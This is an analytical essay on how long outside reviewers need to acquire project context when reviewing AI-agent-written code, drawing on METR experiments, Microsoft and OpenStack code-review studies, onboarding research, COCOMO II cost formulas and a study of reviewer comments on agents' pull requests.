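| 1 | 4.5 | 8 min | 56% |
| 5 | 22.5 | 26 min | 87% |
| 15 | 67.5 | 71 min | 95% |

In the last row, the contractor spends 67.5 minutes learning about the issue. When contractors wrote fixes themselves, they took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers. The similarity may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if contractors had to learn roughly the same things for both jobs. A reviewer who receives one pull request from an agent is like someone scoring a first submission, so the true share for that reviewer could be well above 56%.

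The reviews in this experiment were also simpler than most. Scorers chose one of four grades, and the paper doesn't mention that they had to explain to an author what to change. On four of the six issues the models scored zero or almost zero, and it may not take long to reject a solution that plainly fails. A long piece of agent work would need much more checking. If checking took an hour and outsiders still needed 4.5 extra minutes for context, context would take up only 7% of their review time. But a larger change probably requires more context too.

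### Contractors disagreed with one another

Contractors' scores were much less consistent than maintainers'. The correlation between different maintainers' scores was 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, not the percentage of submissions on which people agreed. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one person's scores that another person's scores can predict, which is about 80% for maintainers and about 30% for contractors.

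This makes the contractors' eight minutes look less impressive. They seem to have stopped before they knew enough to reach a reliable verdict, so the eight minutes don't include the time they would have needed to learn the missing context.

We can get a rough idea of the difference by asking how many contractors it would take to produce a score as reliable as one maintainer's. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of k people's scores:

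R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two people's scores. If ρ is 0.55, the middle of the contractors' range, it takes seven contractors to reach 0.9. At eight minutes each, they spend 56 minutes on a submission that a maintainer scores in 3.5 minutes, which is 16 times as long. The ends of the two ranges give estimates from five to ten contractors.

Even this overstates how well the contractors would do, because averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. If none of the seven knows that another part of the project depends on a function, they will all miss the same problem. Having one of them learn the project would help.

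Part of the disagreement may be about standards. A contractor has to guess which small faults METR's maintainers would want fixed before merging, because that depends on the project's conventions, which are also context. The maintainers' consistency also doesn't guarantee that they were right, since people who work together can make the same mistakes.

### First-time reviewers at Microsoft

There is more evidence on review quality for human-written code. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), studied 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They asked seven developers to rate comments on the developers' own changes, rated another 844 comments themselves, and used all the ratings to train a program to classify comments as useful or not useful. The best single predictor of usefulness was whether the author then changed the code within one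 line of the comment. Across the five projects, the program classified 65.5% of comments as useful.

The figure was 32–37% for people reviewing a file for the first time and 65–71% for people who had reviewed it before. It kept rising until about the fifth review, then levelled off at between 70% and 80%.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gives similar figures, also from Microsoft. Programmers found 33% of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer had no experience of that part of the codebase. The figure rose to about 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. The two papers aren't independent, since Greiler worked on both and both describe Microsoft.

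Other kinds of experience made less difference. The table gives the percentage of useful comments, with the first-year figures showing how reviewers improved after joining the company:

| Project | Reviewer had never edited the files | Reviewer had edited them | Reviewer new to Microsoft | Reviewer after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% | 62% | 67% |
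| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Office | 67% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Exchange | 62% | 63% | no steady trend | no steady trend |

Reviewers who had edited a file ten times did no better than reviewers who had edited it once. Bosu and colleagues think the effect of editing is small because many Microsoft teams have new developers review code before they are allowed to change it. Most reviewers who hadn't edited a file would then already know it from earlier reviews.

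Comments from reviewers on other teams were useful slightly more often than comments from the author's own teammates in all five projects, though the difference was under 1.5 percentage points in four of them. Being outside the author's team therefore seems to matter much less than being new to the code. But people from another Microsoft team may have reviewed the same files many times, so they aren't outsiders in the way METR's contractors were.

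### Questions count against a newcomer

Only a third of a first-time reviewer's comments are useful, but how bad that is depends on what the other two-thirds are. The developers whom Bosu and colleagues interviewed did not consider a question useful if the reviewer asked it only to understand the code, because it did not improve the change. Bosu and colleagues suggest that first-time reviewers ask more of these questions, and that they also misunderstand the design and so report problems that don't exist.

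The Microsoft figures don't show whether a newcomer with a low share of useful comments missed most of the problems or found them and also asked a lot of questions. Suppose two people review the same change and each makes seven comments that improve it. The first knows the file and makes three other comments, so 70% of their comments are useful. The second is new to the file and also asks 13 questions, which brings the share down to 35%. Both helped the author equally, although the newcomer took up more of the author's time.

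The low percentage is therefore good evidence that first-time reviewers lack context, but weaker evidence that they let bad code through. When an agent wrote the change, a first-time reviewer may have nobody to answer their questions.

The quick improvement over three to five reviews is encouraging, but some of it may come from weaker reviewers dropping out rather than from reviewers learning. Authors probably stop inviting people whose comments they ignore. To rule this out, we would need to follow the same people from their first review of a file to their fifth.

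People also avoid reviewing code they don't know. In *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018), 19 of 25 surveyed reviewers who had not responded to a review invitation said it was because they were unfamiliar with that part of the codebase. So the first-time reviewers in the records are probably the ones who felt able to comment. A firm that assigned unfamiliar code to whoever was free could see worse results than Microsoft did.

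Two results from Microsoft are hard to reconcile. About 60% of new employees' comments were useful, compared with 32–37% for people reviewing a file for the first time, yet new employees must be seeing most files for the first time. Perhaps their managers keep giving them the same few files. The program that sorted comments by usefulness also misclassified about one in six when Bosu and colleagues tested it. They had no reason to think its errors were more common for inexperienced reviewers, but they couldn't rule it out.

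### Knowing the file and knowing the project

A later study, Turzo and Bosu's *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (2023), found no such effect in 2,500 comments from Nova, an OpenStack project. Reviewers who had reviewed the file before or had written more of its code did not make more useful comments.

Turzo and Bosu labelled the comments by hand and sorted them into categories such as functional defects, documentation and questions. They also surveyed 160 developers, who rated examples of each category. A comment that wasn't useful scored 0, and a useful one received the average rating for its category, which ranged from 2.7 to 4.5. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how the score depended on 15 features of the reviewer and the change.

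The sample is far smaller than Microsoft's, but that doesn't explain the result. In the model, a tenfold increase in a reviewer's earlier reviews of the file added only 0.02 points to the score (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Reviewers at Microsoft went from one-third to two-thirds useful comments, which would be an increase of more than a whole point on this scale. An effect that large should have been visible even in 2,500 comments, unless it all came between the first review and the second. In that case, the model's smooth curve might have hidden much of it.

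Differences in what the studies counted probably explain some of the conflict. Developers in the OpenStack community generally liked questions and rated them above suggestions about documentation. If newcomers mostly ask questions, they score lower under the Microsoft method but may not under the Nova method. There is a hint of this in the Nova data. Reviewers who had written more of a file left fewer questions and other discussion comments relative to reports of functional defects, even though their average score was no higher than newcomers'.

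Reviewers who knew a file probably also knew the rest of the project better, and the simple percentages that Bosu and colleagues compared don't separate the two. Turzo and Bosu used a model that held other experience constant. In that model, the reviewer's experience of contributing code to the project as a whole was the feature most strongly associated with useful comments. More experienced contributors also raised fewer false alarms relative to the functional defects they found.

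This suggests that knowing the project may matter more than knowing the particular file. That would make sense, because many of the things a reviewer needs, such as conventions and the reasons behind the design, apply across files. But the number of changes somebody has contributed also reflects general skill and commitment, so we can't attribute the whole effect to context. Length of time on the project had a slightly negative association with usefulness. Turzo and Bosu think this is due to casual contributors who joined years ago but have written very little, a group with no real equivalent at Microsoft.

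The Nova model explained little of the variation in scores and covers only one project, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the Microsoft figures apply everywhere. The safest reading is that newcomers to a file comment differently, and whether their comments are also worse depends on the project and what its developers find helpful.

### Defects that reach users

Most people want review to stop bad changes, and useful comments are only a proxy for that. Czerwonka and colleagues report that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. So a reviewer could consistently make useful comments and still miss serious bugs.

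In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) studied post-release bugs across six releases of two open-source systems, OpenStack and the application toolkit Qt. For each module, they counted the people who had written or reviewed changes in the six months before release. They classed anyone who made less than 5% of the module's changes and did less than 5% of its reviewing as lacking expertise. Then they checked whether developers had to fix defects in the module in the two months after release.

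Modules where more of the contributors lacked expertise were more likely to have defects. The association was statistically significant in five of the six releases, after allowing for the module's size and how much it had changed. In four releases, the likelihood of defects rose quickly once more than half of the contributors lacked expertise.

Modules tended to have fewer defects when a larger share of their contributors had written little of the code but reviewed a lot of it. Between 67% and 86% of a typical module's contributors had only reviewed its code, and many of them were core developers of the project. It seems people can become familiar with code by reviewing it, which agrees with the improvement at Microsoft.

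However, the study measured the mix of people around a module, not who approved which change. Also, at most 20 people can each account for 5% of a module's changes, so in a module with 60 contributors, at least 40 must fall below the 5% threshold for writing, however well they know the code. The same limit applies to reviewing. Modules with many contributors will therefore appear to have a high share of inexperienced ones, and they may have more defects simply because so many people are changing them at once. Thongtanunam and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations because they had to leave the number of contributors out of their models, as it was too closely correlated with the share lacking expertise.

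Later work gives another reason for doubt. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated a different study by McIntosh, using the original Qt data and new data from Google Chrome. Their measures included reviewers' expertise and the number of changes that nobody with major experience of the component had written or approved. The apparent effects of these measures varied between releases and depended on which other variables were included. Models without any review measures predicted defects as well or better. Earlier defects, module size and who had written the code were much more dependable predictors.

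A link between unfamiliar reviewers and bugs in released software is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence also comes from ordinary open-source development, where somebody who knows the project sees almost every change before it goes through. We have no comparable data from a project that relied on outsiders to review most of its code.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

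A March 2026 study by METR gives some idea of what maintainers notice in agents' work. METR recruited four maintainers from three open-source Python projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to resolve real issues from SWE-bench Verified. The main results cover only changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

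The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes, even after METR adjusted for reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. To make the adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know which changes were human-written, although they may sometimes have guessed, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model that had 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

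The automated tests are a useful comparison because they are like a reviewer who has been told exactly what to check and knows nothing else. METR sorted the maintainers' rejections into three main kinds:

- The change did not properly resolve the issue, despite passing the tests.
- The change resolved the issue but broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

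Project knowledge should help most with the second kind and with part of the third. A reviewer has to know or find out what depends on a change to see that it breaks something elsewhere, and has to know the project's standards to see that the change ignores them. A good engineer from outside could probably recognise long-winded code without that knowledge, and could often work out that a change doesn't do what the issue asked.

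Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old, and newer models may avoid many of these faults. METR also stresses that the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with style and standards. But someone who knew the project's standards would have to write those instructions, which would move some of the context work from the reviewer to the person setting the task.

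Even people who know a project well don't always agree on what belongs in it. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of the rejections were probably due to the set-up, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, because on average the maintainers judged the human-written changes to be 90% of the way to being acceptable.

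METR did not ask outsiders to review the same changes, so we don't know how many of the maintainers' objections an outsider would have missed. It did ask the maintainers to record how long each review took. A further study could ask engineers of similar skill who had never worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest to review the same 296 changes, with each engineer reviewing only one change per issue. We could then compare their times and verdicts with the maintainers', without the repeated scoring that makes the 56% hard to interpret.

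## How long does it take to become familiar with a project?

METR's contractors remained outsiders throughout its experiment, but a reviewer who stays with a project gradually becomes an insider. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from studies of new employees' ramp-up, the period when a newcomer works below the level they later reach. Published figures range from one day to at least three years, largely because researchers timed different things. A newcomer can get a first change accepted long before producing as much as an established colleague, and can produce that much long before knowing enough to judge changes to the project's central parts. Someone reviewing long agent work may need to judge such changes from the start, but none of these studies measured that ability directly.

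### The first change can come on the first day

Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues (2010) interviewed 18 newcomers to 18 projects at IBM for *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*. Most were experienced developers, and all but one had joined their project within the past year. One committed a bug fix at the end of the first day. Another had never used the programming language or the development environment before but submitted a fix in the first week.

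In *EngThrive*, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) describe how Microsoft measures its developers' productivity. The company wants new engineers to submit a first pull request within seven days and a tenth within the next few weeks. Small fixes can go through this early because they need little knowledge of the project. Houck and colleagues argue that even correcting a typo is useful because the newcomer has to set up the tools, find their way around the codebase and learn how the team reviews code.

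But how quickly new hires make their first change is only weakly related to how much longer they take to match existing employees' output. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2015) measured both times in eight Microsoft product groups. The first ended when a new hire's first change entered the main version of the code, and the second when they reached the median output of existing employees. Most of the correlations were slightly negative, so people who started slowly took, if anything, a little less time afterwards, perhaps because a bigger first task had taught them more.

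New hires with previous experience also took about 20% longer than new graduates to make their first change. Managers may have given them harder work, so they didn't necessarily learn more slowly. But the result suggests that even people with general skill still need to get to know the project.

### Normal output takes months

Rastogi and colleagues compared new hires with existing employees on how many changes they made and how many lines and files they altered. New hires caught up on the number of changes first, then on lines, and finally on files. To protect confidentiality, the researchers reported ramp-up times only as percentages of the longest one. The median new hire matched existing employees on the number of changes after 32–45% of that time, depending on the product group, and on files after 68–100%.

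At the midpoint of each range, newcomers took a little over twice as long to catch up on files as on the number of changes. Rastogi and colleagues think this is because changing several files requires a broader understanding of the task. A manager who counted only changes would therefore conclude that a newcomer was up to speed in about half the time needed to catch up on files. In a follow-up with the same title, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) say that new hires often take several weeks to match existing employees, but their summary gives no more precise figure.

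Researchers measured how many tasks developers on four other projects completed per month. The number levelled off within a few months on three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to 12 months on a large one. When the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising at the end of the three-year study. Developers whose monthly task count had stopped growing were evidently taking on harder tasks.

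*LACY* (Kara, İsmail and colleagues, 2026) reports that new developers at Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer, typically need guidance for about two months before they can work independently. It also cites earlier estimates of three to six months for complete onboarding.

### Learning to judge changes to central parts takes longer

The researchers who followed the four projects also rated how central each task was, meaning how much it mattered to customers, the whole system, the team and future work. Developers' tasks became more central at a roughly constant rate throughout the three years. If central tasks require more context, a developer who reaches a normal task count after six months still has a lot to learn.

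However, managers decide who gets important tasks, and a person may be able to do them before managers trust that person with them. The people still on a project after three years may also be unusually good at it. The three-year figure is therefore weak evidence about how long a reviewer would need, but it suggests that knowledge of a project keeps growing well after output looks normal.

One of the IBM newcomers described a more modest kind of familiarity. This person claimed to know "maybe five percent of the product", but knew where to look when a bug appeared and where a new feature belonged. That is encouraging for reviewers, since nobody can read all of a large codebase. But knowing where to look may not be enough for a reviewer to notice when a change should have altered another part of the project but didn't.

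### What newcomers learn, and what slows them down

The newcomers in the study by Dagenais and colleagues usually began by getting the software to run on their own machines. This took between one week and two months, because they had to wait for passwords or purchase approvals, or follow badly outdated installation instructions. Then they learned the team's tools and working methods through small tasks, most of which depended on the detailed design of one component. That design was often the least documented part of the project, so they had to ask colleagues, search for examples and experiment.

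Teams tended to present the overall architecture in the first few days, but newcomers understood it only later. One said that the explanation "didn't really hit home until later", when they had some experience to connect it with. Teams explained many of the reasons behind the design only when a newcomer asked. One newcomer was working on a bug report when a colleague explained that the reported behavior was deliberate, because the feature had to comply with a standard. A reviewer who didn't know this could have approved a competent fix that violated the standard.

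In the survey by Rastogi and colleagues, 267 of the 405 Microsoft developers who answered a question about poor documentation said that it had delayed their first change. They also blamed slow access permissions, old code, and code that depended on other people's work. Developers without a mentor said they had lost a lot of time.

A newcomer may also have nobody to ask. One participant at IBM went to many meetings about the architecture early on but had most of their questions later, when the people who could have answered them had moved to another project. At Beko, only one or two people understand some critical parts of the code. Newcomers there often didn't know whom to approach, or didn't want to interrupt a busy colleague.

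Some well-known studies are less useful here because the participants were new to the company or the profession as well as to the project. For *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, Sim and Holt (1998) interviewed four newcomers and identified seven patterns in how they settled in. Mehrotra and Berry, in *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, list among the main findings that administrative problems were a major source of frustration. For *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon (2008) watched eight recent graduates at Microsoft for 85 hours and saw them get stuck on communication, collaboration, technical problems, their own thinking, and finding their way around.

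*The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), an account of a talk by Begel, attributes new graduates' problems mainly to poor communication rather than a lack of technical skill. The graduates also read far more than they wrote. An experienced engineer reviewing an unfamiliar project would have to do the same reading but would probably find it easier to ask for help.

### Newcomers also use other people's time

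Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system, and added programmers when it fell behind schedule. He later concluded that this had delayed it further. His generalization, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, became known as Brooks's law. One reason is that someone who knows the project has to stop working on it to teach the new people. For this reason, DeMarco and Lister, whom Mehrotra and Berry quote, call a new employee "quite useless on day one or even worse than useless."

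In interviews with Kara and colleagues, senior developers at Beko estimated that they spend 10 to 20 hours on each new hire, often repeating the same explanations. The estimate may not include the time they lose when questions interrupt their own work. Sim and Holt found mentoring effective but inefficient. A chapter on new developers in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010) links the best results to intensive mentoring in the first month, when newcomers can contribute least.

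Some of this teaching is wasted because people leave. *Do Onboarding Programs Work?* (2015) reports that developers who join open-source projects through onboarding programmes are half as likely as others to become long-term members. Those who need a programme to get started may have been less committed in the first place, but their mentors still spent time teaching them.

C includes only the reviewer's own time spent acquiring context, so it omits the time of anyone who helps. If a reviewer spends half an hour with a maintainer learning how a module works, the firm pays for an hour of work. For small reviews, the help can take more time than it saves. METR's maintainers needed only 3.5 minutes to score a submission, so a contractor who asked one of them a five-minute question would have used more of that maintainer's time than the review would have.

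### From months to hours

A two-month ramp-up isn't two months of learning, because newcomers do some useful work from early on. To get a rough figure in hours, suppose that a month contains 160 working hours and that a newcomer's output rises steadily from nothing to the normal level. The newcomer then loses half of the hours worked during ramp-up:

| Length of ramp-up | Hours worked | Hours of output lost |
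|---|---|---|
| 2 months, as at Beko | 320 | 160 |
| 3 months, as on a small or medium-sized project | 480 | 240 |
| 12 months, as on a large project | 1,920 | 960 |

At Beko, the mentor's 10 to 20 hours would add 6% to 13% to the 160 hours that the newcomer loses. These numbers overstate the time spent learning if newcomers spend some of those hours waiting for passwords or filling in forms. They also leave out anything people learn after reaching normal output.

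A reviewer who only judges changes doesn't need to know how the team plans its work, and a colleague could provide a ready-made environment for running the code. The reviewer still needs to know the detailed design, the reasons behind it and the project's conventions. They may also need to know more than a newcomer does about the business the software serves. The IBM newcomers could usually complete their tasks without fully understanding that business, but a reviewer has to decide whether the task was the right one.

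If a quarter of the lost hours go on things a reviewer needs, that would be 40 hours (one working week) for Beko and 240 hours (six weeks) for the large project. The quarter is a guess, but even a much smaller share would be far more than the extra hour or hour and a half that METR's contractors needed for a single issue. Learning a narrow area is much quicker. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments on a file stopped improving after about five reviews.

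People who only review may also learn less from each hour than people who write code. Half of the IBM newcomers said that being able to run the product and try changing it helped them most. New hires at Microsoft said that preparatory tasks, a category that included code review, lengthened their ramp-up. But that category also included building prototypes, and Rastogi and colleagues measured ramp-up by code changes, which people have less time to make when they are reviewing.

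What the newcomer reviews may also matter. Software managers surveyed by Mehrotra and Berry thought that not knowing the business helps people review requirements, design documents and test plans, because they question things that experts take for granted. They thought it hinders code inspection. When Mehrotra and Berry reread 14 of the IBM interviews, they found only very slight support for giving newcomers the tasks that ignorance is supposed to help. If the managers are right, a firm might get more from an outsider by asking them to question an agent's plan before work begins than by showing them the finished code.

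### Do AI assistants shorten the process?

Most of the figures on speed come from DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* (2025) found that new hires at six multinational companies took 49 days to reach their tenth pull request if they used AI every day, compared with 91 days if they didn't use it. Reock (2026), in *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, used a sample of 400 companies and put the average for daily users at 33 days, down from 39 a few months earlier.

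The difference between 49 and 91 days doesn't show that AI users got to know their projects any sooner. DX didn't assign people to use AI, so daily users may have differed from the others in other ways. DX also reports that daily users continued to submit pull requests about twice as fast after onboarding, at 1.3 a week compared with 0.65. At those rates, ten pull requests take 54 days and 108 days even for people who have nothing left to learn, so the difference in ordinary working speed is enough to explain the whole gap. Reock acknowledges that the time to a tenth pull request doesn't measure the quality of the changes or how deeply new hires understand the systems they are altering.

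Experiments have measured outcomes related to onboarding time. The software vendor Larridin cites studies of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at three large companies, where recent hires gained more productivity than their experienced colleagues, but those studies didn't measure onboarding time itself. *What a Two-Minute Speed Gain Costs Developers in Learning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A library is also much easier to learn than a company's codebase, with its undocumented history.

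The most relevant experiment is by Kara and colleagues, who built an onboarding tool with Beko and tested it on an old finance system of more than 30,000 lines. Learners followed guided tours that explained the code one passage at a time. An AI model wrote some tours by itself, while for others an expert added the reasons behind the design and pointed out what mattered. Learners scored 83% on a quiz after the expert-guided tours and 57% after the AI-only ones.

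Experts, however, rated the learners' understanding almost the same for both kinds of tour, at 79% and 76.8%. The quiz may have favoured people who had heard the points an expert chose to include. The experiment also had no group without any AI, so it can't be used to measure how much time AI saves. It does suggest that recorded tours could save mentors time, since an expert can record a tour once and many newcomers can follow it. Beko's IT director still thinks newcomers need people, because only about 20% of the code handles critical business logic and "AI cannot tell you which 20%".

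AI has also made the first accepted change an even poorer sign of familiarity. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) describes a contributor who had not written C++ for a long time and asked ChatGPT for the code because they lacked confidence in the language. The paper warns researchers to be careful when profiling newcomers by their contributions. A maintainer deciding whom to trust with reviews has the same problem, because a contributor can now have a run of pull requests accepted without having read much of the project.

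Small bug fixes also gave newcomers at IBM a reason to read the code and ask questions. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) warns that coding agents could take over these starter tasks. Organisers of community events report that maintainers already review unverified AI-generated submissions in time they would otherwise have spent mentoring. A project that loses both starter tasks and mentoring may save some work on easy fixes now but later have fewer people who know the code well enough to review the difficult ones.

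## Does the cost grow with the codebase or with what the change touches?

Developers new to a large project can take a year to reach a steady output, compared with a few months on smaller projects. Reviewers may not face the same difference, because those developers were learning to work on many parts of the project, while a reviewer needs only the context that bears on one change.

C, the time a reviewer spends acquiring context, might grow with the total size of the codebase or with the footprint of the change, meaning the files, modules and dependent parts that the change alters or affects. Suppose an outsider needs 30 minutes to acquire the context for a change in a project with 1,000 files. If C is proportional to total size, a change with the same footprint in a project with 10,000 files would require 300 minutes. If C is proportional to the footprint, that change would still require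 30 minutes, and one with twice the footprint would require 60.

Codebases tend to grow, and agents speed this up. If C grows with the total size of the codebase, even small changes will take steadily more effort to review, and a team can do little about it. If C grows with the footprint of the change, a team can limit C by asking agents for smaller changes and keeping the parts of the project separate.

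### The same ten lines in two places

Suppose an online shop's codebase has 2,000 files, and an agent changes ten lines that format the dates on printed invoices. Only one other file uses this code. The reviewer reads two files, and would read the same two if the codebase had 20,000.

Now suppose the agent changes ten lines in a shared function that interprets the dates customers type in, and 140 other files call that function. The reviewer has to find out whether any of them relies on the old behaviour, as the returns page might if it treats an empty date as today's date. A codebase with 20,000 files might have 1,400 callers, so the same ten-line change affects more code as the codebase grows.

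Modular design makes the invoice case more common. Programmers divide a system into modules that use one another only through interfaces, which specify what a module accepts and returns. As long as a module's interface behaves as before, a reviewer can ignore the inside of every other module. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) includes a formula for the number of interfaces that need rechecking when a change alters k of a system's m modules:

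N = k(m − k) + k(k − 1)/2

The first term counts the interfaces between altered and unaltered modules, and the second counts those among the altered modules. Altering two of ten modules means rechecking 17 of the 45 interfaces, or 38%. The formula assumes that every module has an interface with every other, so the work grows with the size of the system: altering one module requires 9 checks in a system of ten modules and 99 in a system of a hundred. If the designers limit each module to four interfaces, altering one requires four checks in either system.

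Some dependencies don't go through an interface. If a nightly accounting program reads the printed invoices and expects the day before the month, the ten "isolated" lines can break it even though it never calls them. One of Murphy-Hill's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved its own problem but would have broken how people view their mail "like 99% of the time". The team realised this only after the fix had gone in.

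A search tool can list a function's callers in seconds, however large the project is, but it can miss programs that rely on the format of the function's output without calling it. A reviewer has to know about such a program already or go looking for it, and a larger codebase has more places to look. These hidden dependencies are the main reason to think that total size might matter even for small changes.

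### What a cost model charges for unfamiliarity

COCOMO II, a model calibrated on 161 projects, estimates how many person-months a software project will take. It is old and covers modifying code, not reviewing it, but it is one of the few models that quantify unfamiliarity with the code.

The model converts a modification of existing code into the number of new lines that would take the same effort to write. It starts by combining three percentages:

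AAF = 0.4·DM + 0.3·CM + 0.3·IM

- DM is the percentage of the existing design that the programmers modify.
- CM is the percentage of the existing code that they modify.
- IM is the effort of integrating and testing the result, as a percentage of the normal effort for software of that size.

AAF, the adaptation adjustment factor, measures how much is changing. If it is 50 or less, the next step is

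AAM = [AA + AAF(1 + 0.02·SU·UNFM)] / 100

AAM, the adaptation adjustment modifier, is the number by which we multiply the size of the existing code. The formula has three further terms:

- AA is the effort of assessing whether the existing code suits its new use and fitting its description into that of the whole product. It runs from 0 to 8.
- SU is the penalty for having to understand the code. It runs from 10 for clear, well-documented code to 50 for tangled, obscure code.
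- UNFM is the programmer's unfamiliarity with the code. It runs from 0 for somebody who works with it every day to 1 for somebody who has never seen it.

Take a module of 5,000 lines, and suppose that a change modifies 5% of its design and 10% of its code and needs 20% of the normal integration effort. AAF is then 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. With AA at zero, a programmer who knows the module does the equivalent of writing 11% of 5,000 lines, or 550 new lines. The equivalent for other programmers depends on the quality of the code:

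| Code quality | Completely familiar (UNFM 0) | Somewhat familiar (UNFM 0.4) | Completely unfamiliar (UNFM 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear (SU 10) | 550 lines | 594 lines | 660 lines |
| Average (SU 30) | 550 lines | 682 lines | 880 lines |
| Very obscure (SU 50) | 550 lines | 770 lines | 1,100 lines |

Unfamiliarity at most doubles the equivalent size, and only for the worst code. For that code, r (as defined earlier) is 2 and context takes up 50% of the outsider's time. For average code, r is 1.6 and context takes up 38%. Effort rises slightly faster than size in COCOMO II, so the worst-case r for a large project could be nearer 2.2 than 2. For maintenance work, the manual uses a different factor, 1 + (SU/100)·UNFM, which cannot exceed 1.5.

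Even a doubling is far below METR's tenfold gap for writing fixes, though it is close to the ratio of 2.3 for reviewing.

COCOMO II fails on tiny fixes because it multiplies the understanding penalty by the amount of change. The penalty for changing 5% of a module is a tenth of the penalty for changing 50%, and it falls to zero as the change shrinks. The manual itself reports evidence against this. In a NASA analysis of nearly 3,000 reused modules, costs started at about 5% even when nobody modified the code, and small modifications were disproportionately expensive. The manual attributes this mainly to the effort of understanding the software and checking its interfaces.

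The AA term could produce a much larger gap, because it is a percentage of the whole module, however little of it changes. Suppose a change is so small that AAF is 1, the code is very obscure, and only the outsider has to assess the module, with AA at its maximum of 8. The insider's effort is then 1% of the module's size. The outsider's is 10%, with 8% for assessing the module and 2% for making the change. The manual doesn't use AA this way, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a tenfold gap is likely when an outsider has to learn a whole module to change a few lines.

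Cost may grow with the size of the component being changed, a third possibility between the change's footprint and the total size of the codebase. Niessink and van Vliet (1997), in *Predicting maintenance effort with function points*, studied changes to one major system over 18 months. They found that the size of the component affected effort much more than the size of the change, which they had expected to be the main factor. This evidence comes from a single system and concerns the effort of making changes, not reviewing them.

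Total size was a poor predictor in an earlier version of COCOMO, which based its maintenance estimates on the size of the whole product. For a product of 10 million lines, the estimates were much too high because most of the product "was not being touched by the changes". The developers switched to counting only the code that programmers add or modify.

### Do reviewers of larger projects mention more outside code?

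More recent evidence on total size comes from code review. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers mention existing code that a pull request does not touch. In one project, an agent changed swapParent.ts, and a reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in another file, so the reviewer must have known about it or found it outside the change.

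Farrag collected 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 public GitHub repositories. A program picked out the names of files, functions and other items in each comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. In 6.5% of the comments (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 7.5%), at least one name matched something outside the files that the pull request changed. Larger repositories contain more names and so produce more accidental matches. To allow for this, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where 1.1% of the comments matched.

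Comments about outside code were more common in larger repositories. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (interval 1.15 to 1.59). Farrag's model predicts a share of 3.1% for a repository near the small end of the size range, 4.7% in the middle and 6.7% near the large end.

The odds rise slowly with repository size. Ten times as many files multiplies them by 1.35, whereas proportional growth would multiply them by ten. The odds therefore grow roughly as the number of files raised to the power 0.13, so a repository with 100 times as many files has odds only 1.8 times as high.

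Even this slow rise may stop in larger repositories, since it came mainly from the difference between small and mid-sized projects. Below 1,500 code files, the odds ratio was 1.67 (interval 1.14 to 2.43). At or above that size it was 0.97, but the interval (0.67 to 1.41) is wide enough to allow either a real rise or a real fall. Farrag chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but a test that didn't depend on it also found that the curve flattens.

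In a check on a sample of comments, the program found only 59% of the true references to outside code on agents' pull requests, and about 18% of the comments it flagged were flagged wrongly. When Farrag corrected for these errors, the odds ratio in a simplified model fell from 1.56 to 1.22, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Farrag expected insiders (a repository's owners, members and collaborators) to mention outside code more often than other reviewers, but they did not (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.68 to 1.17). This makes it harder to treat these comments as a sign of project knowledge, although GitHub's labels are a rough guide to who knows a project, since regular contributors often have no formal role. Another explanation is that a larger repository contains more helper functions and conventions to mention, whoever is reviewing.

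Comments on human-written pull requests in the same repositories showed almost the same rise, with an odds ratio of 1.41 compared with 1.40 for agents' pull requests.

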